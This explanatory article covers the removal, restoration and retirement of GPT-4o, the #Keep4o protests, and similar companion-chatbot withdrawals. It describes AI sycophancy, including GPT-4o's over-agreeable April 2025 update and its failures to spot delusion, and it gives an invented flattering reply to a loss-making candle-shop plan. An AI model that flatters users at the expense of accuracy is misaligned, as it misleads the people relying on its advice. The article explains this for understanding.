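# User protests against less flattering AI models, and the pressure to make them warm again

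## GPT-4o, warmth and sycophancy: what the terms mean

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that learns from text to write replies, which the American company OpenAI put into its chatbot ChatGPT in May 2024. Many users liked its friendly manner; critics thought it told people what they wanted to hear. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it called "less effusively agreeable" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Some users protested, many of them under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI gave the model back to paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Much of the dispute is about whether those users had lost a kind manner or flattery. A company could in principle offer a kind manner in a model that also tells people when they are wrong, but if customers want flattery, giving them what they ask for means training models to mislead them. Any company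 that trains a chatbot on its users' approval faces the same question.

### What GPT-4o was

GPT-4o worked with images and sound as well as text, and OpenAI launched it as its flagship. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, by the independent researcher Wu (2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from 13 May 2024 to 7 August 2025, and stayed in ChatGPT for 641 days in total. Only the model ChatGPT started with had been the default for as long.

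Through those months, the name GPT-4o covered a series of versions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2024 update that users "tend to prefer", though OpenAI said it could not yet explain exactly how the replies differed. The November 2024 version wrote more naturally. The January 2025 version used more emoji, and early testers of the March 2025 version thought it used fewer. In late April, OpenAI released an update and reversed it within days because it was too agreeable. Someone who used ChatGPT daily from 2024 to the summer of 2025 therefore met several personalities under one name, and a request to "bring back GPT-4o" is a request for one of the later ones.

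### How a chat model gets a personality

After that April update, OpenAI described its training method in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company starts with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage and has no settled manner. It then trains the model further in two stages, together called post-training.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. If those responses open by acknowledging how the user feels, the model learns that habit as well as the facts.

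The second step is reinforcement learning. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated kinds of response become more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals. According to OpenAI, these include whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its written rules, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight, which determines how much it counts when signals conflict.

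A small invented calculation shows how much hangs on this. Suppose there are only two signals, accuracy and user liking, and that the total reward is their weighted sum:

reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × liking

Here w is the weight on liking, and 1 − w is the weight on accuracy. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for liking, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.2, the frank answer wins, 0.82 to 0.66. With w at 0.6, the flattering answer wins, 0.78 to 0.66. The two tie when w is about 0.43, so raising w past that point makes training favor flattery, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's account gives no figures for its own weights, and real training uses more than two signals. But OpenAI came to believe that the changes in its April update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main signal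 that kept flattery in check.

User approval also matters in testing before release. OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one, and compares their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. A model that learned to please users during training can therefore pass the test for the same reason. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each candidate model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks", which can catch problems that don't show up in the test results.

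The next layer is the system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation. Editing it doesn't change the trained model, so a company can rewrite it in an evening. During the April trouble, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the behaviour, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier model. In January 2026 it edited the prompt in the other direction, making GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational" by default. Settings that let users pick a tone, such as Friendly, add another layer.

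*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec gives the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In a revision published before GPT-4.5, OpenAI also asked for a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise, The Decoder reported. OpenAI's stated aim was therefore to combine warmth and candour, both before and after the protest.

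### Warmth, validation and sycophancy

Warmth is a friendly, caring or encouraging tone, whatever the content of the answer. Validation means telling users that their feeling, belief or decision makes sense. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. Validation is only sometimes sycophantic, because a user's feeling may make sense even when the decision it led to does not.

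In an invented example, a user writes: "I'm leaving my job to open a candle shop with my £40,000 savings. Rent is £3,000 a month. I'll sell ten candles a day at £12, and each costs me £5 to make. We'll open 26 days a month. I'm so excited! What do you think?" Three possible answers, also invented, illustrate the difference.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Cold and accurate | "The plan loses money. Ten candles a day bring in £1,820 a month after materials, and the rent is £3,000. You need about 17 sales a day to cover rent, before paying yourself. Do not resign on these figures." |
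| Warm and accurate | "I can hear how much you want this, and it's a lovely thing to want. I'd hold off on resigning, though. On your numbers the shop makes £1,820 a month after materials, and the rent alone is £3,000. You'd need about 17 sales a day before you could pay yourself anything. Could you try a weekend market stall first and see how many you sell?" |
| Warm and sycophantic | "I love this! Leaving a safe job for something you care about takes real courage, and you clearly have a gift. Ten candles a day is a modest target, and your margin on each one is excellent. Trust your instincts and go for it!" |

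The first two answers give the same arithmetic and advice, but the second also validates the excitement. The third validates the decision to resign. A fourth answer, "The plan is sound. Proceed," would be both cold and sycophantic.

The third answer contains hardly a checkable falsehood. Ten sales a day may well be modest, and £7 on a £12 candle is a good margin. The harm comes from leaving out the rent. This is the kind of case that Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, had in mind when they argued that a definition should not depend on factual error. They propose three conditions, all of which an answer must meet to count as sycophantic:

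- The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
- The model shifts toward that cue, by endorsing it, praising it without grounds, or carrying on as if it were true. A friendly tone alone does not count.
- The shift damages what they call epistemic integrity: the answer loses factual grounding, leaves a premise unexamined, overstates its certainty, or drops a correction or an alternative that the user needed.

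All three candle answers respond to a cue (the user's plan and her hope for approval), but only the third moves toward the plan and drops the correction. The test also avoids labelling some answers sycophantic that a cruder test would. If the shop's figures had added up, "go for it" would have been genuine agreement. If the user had come back with a signed order for 300 candles a month, a model that changed its mind would have been responding to new evidence. Li and colleagues tried the scheme on only 48 items and call the result preliminary. Applying condition three also requires judging what a good answer would have included, which is easy with a candle shop's rent and much harder with a quarrel between friends.

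Researchers also divide sycophancy by its target. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, where it flatters the user directly. The experiment covers only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has stated no view, so that ignorance isn't counted as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes explicit flattery ("you clearly have a gift") from implicit flattery, which works through validation and accepting the user's framing of the problem. The candle answer contains both explicit and implicit flattery. OpenAI also uses the word "sycophancy" broadly. In its account of April 2025, it included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

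People can feel some of these differences. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated answers at five levels of validation, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". The answers seemed more sycophantic at each level, with an especially sharp rise between the affirming level and the one above it. Critical answers felt least warm. Past a certain point, more validation didn't make answers feel warmer, except in questions about conflicts in personal relationships, where the most extreme flattery felt warmer again.

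Other evidence suggests that warmth and sycophancy overlap. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire, developed over four studies, for judging sycophancy where no right answer exists. One of its three components, excitement, was associated with favourable views of the model, while another, obsequiousness, was not. Sycophancy also overlapped with how empathetic the model seemed. A user who says that GPT-4o was warm may be describing its tone, its flattery or a mixture, and may be unable to tell which. Training a model to be warm can also make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models tuned for warmth gave more wrong answers, and the increase was larger when users stated a belief of their own.

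### Default models, legacy models, the router and retirement

In ChatGPT, the default model answers unless the user picks another. When GPT-5 became the default, it replaced GPT-4o and four other models at once for signed-in users. A legacy model is an older model that a company keeps available as an option after replacing it. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations get such access for "a limited transition period" so that they can adapt their work. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers should expect a legacy model to be removed at some point.

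GPT-5 arrived with a router, the part of ChatGPT that selects which model answers each message. It chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models. In September 2025 the company also began using it to send sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, whichever one the user had selected. Wu records that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its manner could therefore be moved to another model at an emotional moment, even though GPT-4o was still available in the menu.

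OpenAI later restored some of that choice in its menus. With GPT-5.5, in 2026, users could turn off automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*). By November 2026, paying users could set the amount of thinking themselves and keep GPT-5.6 Sol as an alternative to GPT-6 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*). Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna.

Retiring a model means withdrawing it from a product. OpenAI sells access to its models through ChatGPT and through its API (application programming interface), which lets developers call a model from their own software. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February and that nothing would change in the API "at this time". The word "deprecated" causes confusion because OpenAI has used it in two ways. In the API, it means that OpenAI has announced an end date but the model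 still runs until then. The company has also used it for ChatGPT models that were already gone.

GPT-4o therefore has several end dates, taken from Wu, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and OpenAI's list of API shutdowns.

| Where GPT-4o ran | Last date |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT conversations | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's own (chatgpt-4o-latest) | 17 February 2026 |
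| Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) on business, enterprise and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
| API, the dated versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

Old conversations stayed in users' accounts, but newer models now continue them. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they run on separate models with a similar base. The API was only a partial substitute for the old model. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a dated copy of the later GPT-4o, so the newest fixed version that developers can call is from November 2024. That version predates the 2025 updates that shaped the model people were talking to when GPT-5 replaced it.

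## How GPT-4o was removed, restored and retired

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o in stages since August 2025. Users protested in large numbers that month and again in early 2026, but OpenAI reversed only the first withdrawal. The order of events is therefore relevant to how far user demand can influence a company.

### The first removal, 7 August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and made it the default for everyone signed in to ChatGPT. Accounts switched over gradually, and each lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), a blog post written on 8 August, reproduces OpenAI's release note listing the removed models. They were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.5 and four versions of the o3 and o4-mini reasoning models. OpenAI gave no transition period. When a user opened an old conversation,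 ChatGPT moved it to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, so even long-running GPT-4o chats continued with GPT-5.

Paying users still had a menu, but OpenAI had deliberately limited it to versions of GPT-5. According to Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters before the launch that the old menu was a "very confusing mess". Willison thought the old menu also left many people on GPT-4o, the default, so they never tried the better models that OpenAI had released since. OpenAI was also worried about GPT-4o itself, and admitted in a post shortly before the launch that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

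The API did not change, so developers could still call GPT-4o from their programs on the day ChatGPT subscribers lost it. Willison expected a small number of determined users to move to other chat services that ran on the API.

OpenAI also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Wu lists this among the public gestures that led users to question OpenAI's attitude toward them.

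### The reversal, 8 to 12 August 2025

On Friday 8 August, OpenAI's team was taking questions on Reddit, and Willison judged that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in the thread. A few minutes before noon Pacific time, Altman replied that OpenAI would "bring it back for plus users" (subscribers to the Plus plan) and "watch usage to determine how long to support it".

Press accounts give different dates for this reversal. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says OpenAI changed course within 24 hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* says Altman announced the return on Sunday 10 August, and Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) says the reversal took five days. OpenAI promised the model's return on 8 August, about a day after the launch. Willison's post confirms that date, because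 he added Altman's reply to the post six minutes after the reply appeared. On 12 August, Altman announced that all paying users had the model. Techzine's figure refers to the promise, while Clubic's refers to the wider return. Platformer's date probably refers to a later post in which Altman repeated the promise and raised usage limits.

In a post on X during those days, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He concluded that different users needed good ways to customise the product. In another post he said that people were more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users relied on in their work. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*,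 which collected these posts, reported that Plus users at first had to choose "Show legacy models" in their settings before GPT-4o would appear.

In the second stage, on Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paid users, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported the next day. Free users did not get it back. A separate switch brought back o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 returned only for the more expensive Pro plan because, Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models).

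In the same post, he wrote a sentence that campaigners later held against him: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." This promised a warning but did not commit him to keeping the model. In his earlier Reddit reply, he had made the model's future depend on how many people used it.

It is hard to tell how much GPT-4o's warmth contributed to its return, because users complained about several things at once. Platformer distinguished users who felt a personal loss from those with professional complaints, such as a broken workflow or a suspicion that the router was sending them to cheaper models. Goldman reported that developers complained of worse performance and that OpenAI repaired faulty routing. OpenAI would have had good reason to restore the old models even if nobody had missed GPT-4o's manner. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had brought GPT-4o back because some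 Plus and Pro users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth.

### Sensitive chats go to other models, September and October 2025

On 2 September OpenAI announced that its router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in its history of the campaign, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that in late September users who had selected GPT-4o began to notice another model replying when the talk turned to emotional subjects. They started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o.

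Turley publicly explained the switching as a safety measure on 27 September, more than three weeks after the announcement. On 3 October OpenAI changed the router to pass the sensitive parts of conversations with any non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o, to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, and said that it now did as well on such questions as the slower reasoning model.

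For example, a hypothetical subscriber planning a funeral might get GPT-4o's help with the guest list and the reading, but a reply from GPT-5 when she writes that she can't stop crying. She paid to be able to choose her model, and may have chosen GPT-4o for conversations like that one. From her perspective, OpenAI took GPT-4o away when she most wanted it, and the menu did not show the change.

The word "hidden" is only partly fair. OpenAI had published the policy before users noticed its effects, and users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. But a person has to suspect a switch before asking about it, and Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering. The charge of removal is also only partly right, because ordinary conversations stayed with GPT-4o. OpenAI had a serious reason for moving the others, since a model that tends to agree may serve a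 person in acute distress badly. But it could have put a notice in the chat when it moved them.

Two events in November made GPT-4o's future look shorter. On 6 November an OpenAI staff member who posts on X as "roon" called the model "insufficiently aligned", meaning its behaviour fell too far short of what its makers intended, and wrote that he hoped it would die soon. Wu reports that he later deleted the post. On 18 November OpenAI told developers that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, on 17 February 2026. The notice did not say how long GPT-4o would remain in consumer products, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model*.

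### The retirement, January to April 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. The original GPT-5 models, whose retirement it had already announced, would be removed the same day. OpenAI gave a separate explanation only for GPT-4o. It wrote that users' feedback on the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that those improvements were now in place, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

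The usage argument followed from Altman's statement on Reddit in August that support would depend on usage. Campaigners dispute the usage figure. Publicly, OpenAI attributed the retirement to replacement and low demand. It did not cite safety, although it was by then facing lawsuits over users' conversations with GPT-4o.

OpenAI said the API would not change, but this was true only for the dated versions of GPT-4o. It had already notified developers in November that the version used in ChatGPT would be removed from the API four days after it left ChatGPT.

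Subscribers had 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* contrasted the announcement with Altman's promise of "plenty of notice". After the August launch, Platformer had argued that people deserved at least several months to move from one model to another. As of June 2026, OpenAI's policy for developers sets a minimum notice period of six months for established models and three months for specialised variants. The shortest period in the policy, about two weeks, is close to what ChatGPT subscribers got, but it applies to preview models, which OpenAI advises businesses not to rely on.

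In OpenAI's defence, the first removal had made it clear that GPT-4o would eventually be retired, and subscribers had kept it for six months after that. But nobody outside the company knew the end date until 29 January. OpenAI has since given more notice. In May 2026 it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reported that in November OpenAI gave about a month's notice for GPT-5.6 and said it would generally retire models two generations back to free computing power for newer ones.

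Users protested again. Some posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and others filled the comments on Altman's livestream, according to 量子位. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, started in April 2025 before the first removal, passed 20,000 signatures. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, as planned.

The circumstances suggest why the second protest failed when the first had succeeded so quickly. The August removal disrupted many kinds of users at once, on a day when OpenAI also had to defend a faulty router. By February the newer models had been in use for months, and OpenAI could point to a tone setting called Friendly as a substitute. The people still objecting were probably mostly those who wanted GPT-4o in particular. The lawsuits may also have hardened OpenAI's position, though the company did not say so.

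On the day it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI moved ordinary GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5.2. By the spring, it was directing them to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. OpenAI had offered two models to satisfy GPT-4o's admirers, and it removed one of them, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

Organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers had lost it, but only inside custom GPTs. Many colleagues may share one of these tailored tools, so changing its model can disrupt a whole team's work. OpenAI moved individual users' custom GPTs to newer models without the extra time.

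### The campaign after the retirement

The protesters kept campaigning but asked for less as time went on. On 2 February, after OpenAI had announced the retirement, some of them started a petition for the company to release GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its maker. Granting the request would have let OpenAI stop serving GPT-4o while leaving the public a copy. The petition had 472 signatures by October, far fewer than the one to keep the model in ChatGPT.

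On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users describing how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. One participant wrote that they had made their demands and left with nothing.

At the end of July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Developers had never had a dated copy of that version. The coalition cited OpenAI's safety report of August 2024, which had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. If OpenAI had not decided whether to publish the weights, the coalition asked it to at least commit publicly to not deleting them.

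On 7 October 2026, a supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed another plan, called "archival open weights". He asked OpenAI to adopt a general policy for retired models and to release only the finished GPT-4o, without its training data, internal tools or post-training methods. He compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. He also accused OpenAI of inconsistency for treating the model as outdated enough to retire but too valuable to ever release. These views are less contradictory than he suggested, because a model can be too expensive to keep serving while its release could still reveal information that would help a competitor.

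OpenAI had not replied to these requests by 11 October, according to 量子位. The original petition then had 23,930 signatures, about 3,000 more than in mid-February, when TechRadar's *« On l'a perdu »* reported close to 21,000. Most of the signatures came before or around the retirement.

### The end of GPT-4o in the API

After April the API was the last place where OpenAI still offered a text version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has been ending that access too. On 22 April 2026 it announced that the oldest version, from the model's launch in May 2024, would shut down on 23 October along with other old models. It said this would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model.

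The shutdown appears to have gone ahead on time. By 18 November, OpenAI's deprecations page no longer listed the May 2024 version among upcoming shutdowns. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reported that o3-mini and o4-mini, from the same batch, had been shut down on 23 October, but it did not mention GPT-4o.

On 14 October, nine days before that deadline, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027. It will shut down GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini the same day. OpenAI's deprecations page still listed that date on 26 November, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Notice periods for GPT-4o have varied widely.

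| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Last day | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| May 2024 version in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| August and November 2024 versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

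The notice period in the last row is shorter than the minimum of six months that OpenAI promises for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out. On 30 October someone complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The post had no replies by 23 November, so this withdrawal has upset people there much less than the ChatGPT withdrawal upset subscribers.

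GPT-6 Luna is the recommended replacement for all five versions in that batch. It costs less per token (the unit of text by which OpenAI charges). But Digital Matters warned that it reasons before answering by default, which can slow replies and break older software that calls it. Companies that fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on their own examples, will lose those versions on the same day. Speech and transcription models with "4o" in their names will shut down on separate dates between 6 January and 26 February 2027.

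Even the January date may not be final for every customer. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they can keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity through its sales team.

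## Other protests over changed or withdrawn chatbots

Users had protested over a changed chatbot two and a half years before OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. The list covers 19 platforms, of which 16 were built for companionship or emotional support and three, including ChatGPT, are general assistants. The companies gave safety or legal reasons for half of the changes and commercial reasons for 11. Except where users lost access altogether, Do and colleagues included a change only if they could document that users had objected, so the list can't show how often companies change a chatbot without complaint.

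### Replika, February 2023

Replika is an app in which users talk to a character of their own. Its American maker, Luka, markets it as a companion that cares. Roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their character, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). For $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, subscribers could make the character a partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play with it, from flirting to explicit messages.

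On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. It gave Replika's developer, Luka, 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play everywhere without warning users, so characters that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

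Users wrote on Reddit and Discord that they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Many didn't know why the change had happened or whether it would last. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some users described their companions as "cold" or "lobotomized". Free users, who had never had the erotic feature, also said their characters' personalities had changed.

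On 24 March, seven weeks after the removal, Luka let users return to their original Replika, including erotic role-play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After 3 February, daily posts quadrupled from 93 to 374. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, from about a quarter of all posts to nearly two in five. Posts with phrases about mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, and posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Some users were grieving, and many were also angry customers. When the researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had labelled sad, they found that 65 did express sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion.

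No similar swing appeared in the same weeks of 2022 or around an ordinary Replika update in June 2023, so the February events probably caused this one. But the comparison can't separate the effect of losing the feature from the effect of the company's silence about it, and people who post in a Replika forum are probably more attached to the chatbot than the average user.

### Why an update can feel like a loss

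De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to "identity discontinuity", a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one. To test this, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion behaved as before, and others read that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the old version. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original companion.

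| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return reduced the sense of loss but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, the same option raised the score, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

Another experiment, with 302 users, more closely resembles the arrival of GPT-5 because the imagined updates were improvements. Mourning averaged 14 for an unchanged companion, 21 for one that understood language better, and 40 for one so capable that it could be in love with hundreds of other users at once. Participants agreed that both updated versions were technically better. OpenAI could therefore have been right that GPT-5 was the stronger model, and its release could still have caused a sense of loss. However, participants were responding to imagined events, and people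 may predict their own grief badly.

The same team later studied the Replika update and the GPT-5 launch together, using 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that after both updates people wrote more negatively, described the change as a loss more often and were more likely to want the old version back. The Replika update removed sexual content from a companion app, while the GPT-5 launch replaced a general assistant, so the reaction does not depend on the product being romantic.

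### The Soulmate shutdown

Soulmate, another companion app, closed later in 2023. Its operator gave users about a week's notice and, by Do and colleagues' criteria, no practical help with the transition. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered open-ended questions from Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, who published the results in 2024 as *Deletion, departure, death*.

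Users saw the end of Soulmate as a product being discontinued, a relationship breaking up, or a death, and some moved between these views. Most described it as a death, literal or metaphorical. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform, which makes sense if the companion is a character that can exist apart from the app. According to Syracuse University's iSchool, a few were only disappointed, while others were distraught and turned to fellow users in forums. Users knew they had been talking to an AI. Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

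Her respondents answered a request on a forum, so the study shows what kinds of reaction occur but not how common they are. Other users may have kept quiet; a former Replika user told Dazed that few people want to talk about such losses because of the stigma of using a companion chatbot.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied a wider set of endings, including those that users chose. They built their categories from posts in five Reddit communities rather than testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. People's reactions depended on whom they held responsible, how human they thought the companion was, and whether they thought the change was final. People who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, while those who believed the change could be undone tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it.

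That last finding seems to conflict with the experiment in which an option to go back reduced mourning, but the people in the experiment were told they could return, while the people on Reddit only hoped to. If both findings hold, a company does the least harm by either restoring the old version or saying clearly that it is gone. Altman did neither in August 2025 when he promised to watch usage before deciding how long to support GPT-4o.

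### Measuring distress across many cases

Do and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of such changes on users, for the 19 events with a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list gave scores for language associated with grief. Put simply, their model treats a forum's score on a given day as a sum:

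score = usual level + existing trend + changes in unrelated forums + jump at the event + (change in trend × days since the event)

The unrelated forums, which were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, control for anything that was affecting Reddit in general. The jump is the immediate effect of the event.

Anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and the emotional intensity of grief language jumped. The increases were larger on several measures when the company removed a way of relating to the chatbot, as in the withdrawal of GPT-4o, than when it only made the chatbot worse or less convenient. Immediate results were also worse on several measures when the company offered no practical help, such as exported conversations or temporary access to the old model. Do and colleagues cite an experiment which found that warning people before the end reduced their feeling of loss, especially if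 they were more attached.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The software learned to recognise suicidal language from a forum for suicidal people, and it could mistake a sentence like "they killed her", written about a deleted character, for suicidal language. The number of posts on the Replika forums also quadrupled, so some of the rise in distress may come from people who had not been posting before. Nobody can diagnose an individual from a forum's average language.

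### Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Sonnet model in July 2025. Wired reported that admirers held a mock funeral for it in San Francisco early the next month, days before GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT. Anthropic did not bring Claude 3 Sonnet back.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed about future models. One of its reasons was that some users value a particular model and lose something when it is retired. Anthropic did not promise to keep retired models available to users, though it said it was exploring this for some models. The coalition that wrote to OpenAI in July 2026 asked for a similar assurance about GPT-4o's weights.

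The extent of the protest over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. In *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a 2026 post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user argued that the model's reasoning, creative depth and manner had no substitute. The user compared Google's plans to retire the model with the end of GPT-4o, pointed to a submission on #Keep4o to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and objected to companies describing users' complaints as unhealthy attachment. Someone replied with sympathy about the need for notice and a link to Google's feedback form, but nobody in the thread announced a change of plan. One post is thin evidence of a wider protest, although its author claimed that many developers agreed. It does show that by then at least one user was citing #Keep4o as a precedent in a dispute with another company.

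### GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT's voice modes

After the August 2025 protest, OpenAI brought back GPT-4.5 only for Pro subscribers. When it set 27 June 2026 as the model's last day in ChatGPT, it counted GPT-4.5 among "older models with limited usage", which paying users could reach only through their settings. Probably few people relied on it by then.

ChatGPT's voice modes caused more trouble. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two older modes on 11 December. Standard voice turns speech into text, has a model write an answer and then reads it out. Advanced voice handles the audio directly but waits for the speaker to finish. The replacement, GPT-Live, can listen and speak at the same time, and says "mhmm" while the user is talking. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) noted that people who liked the older modes' pacing would lose that option.

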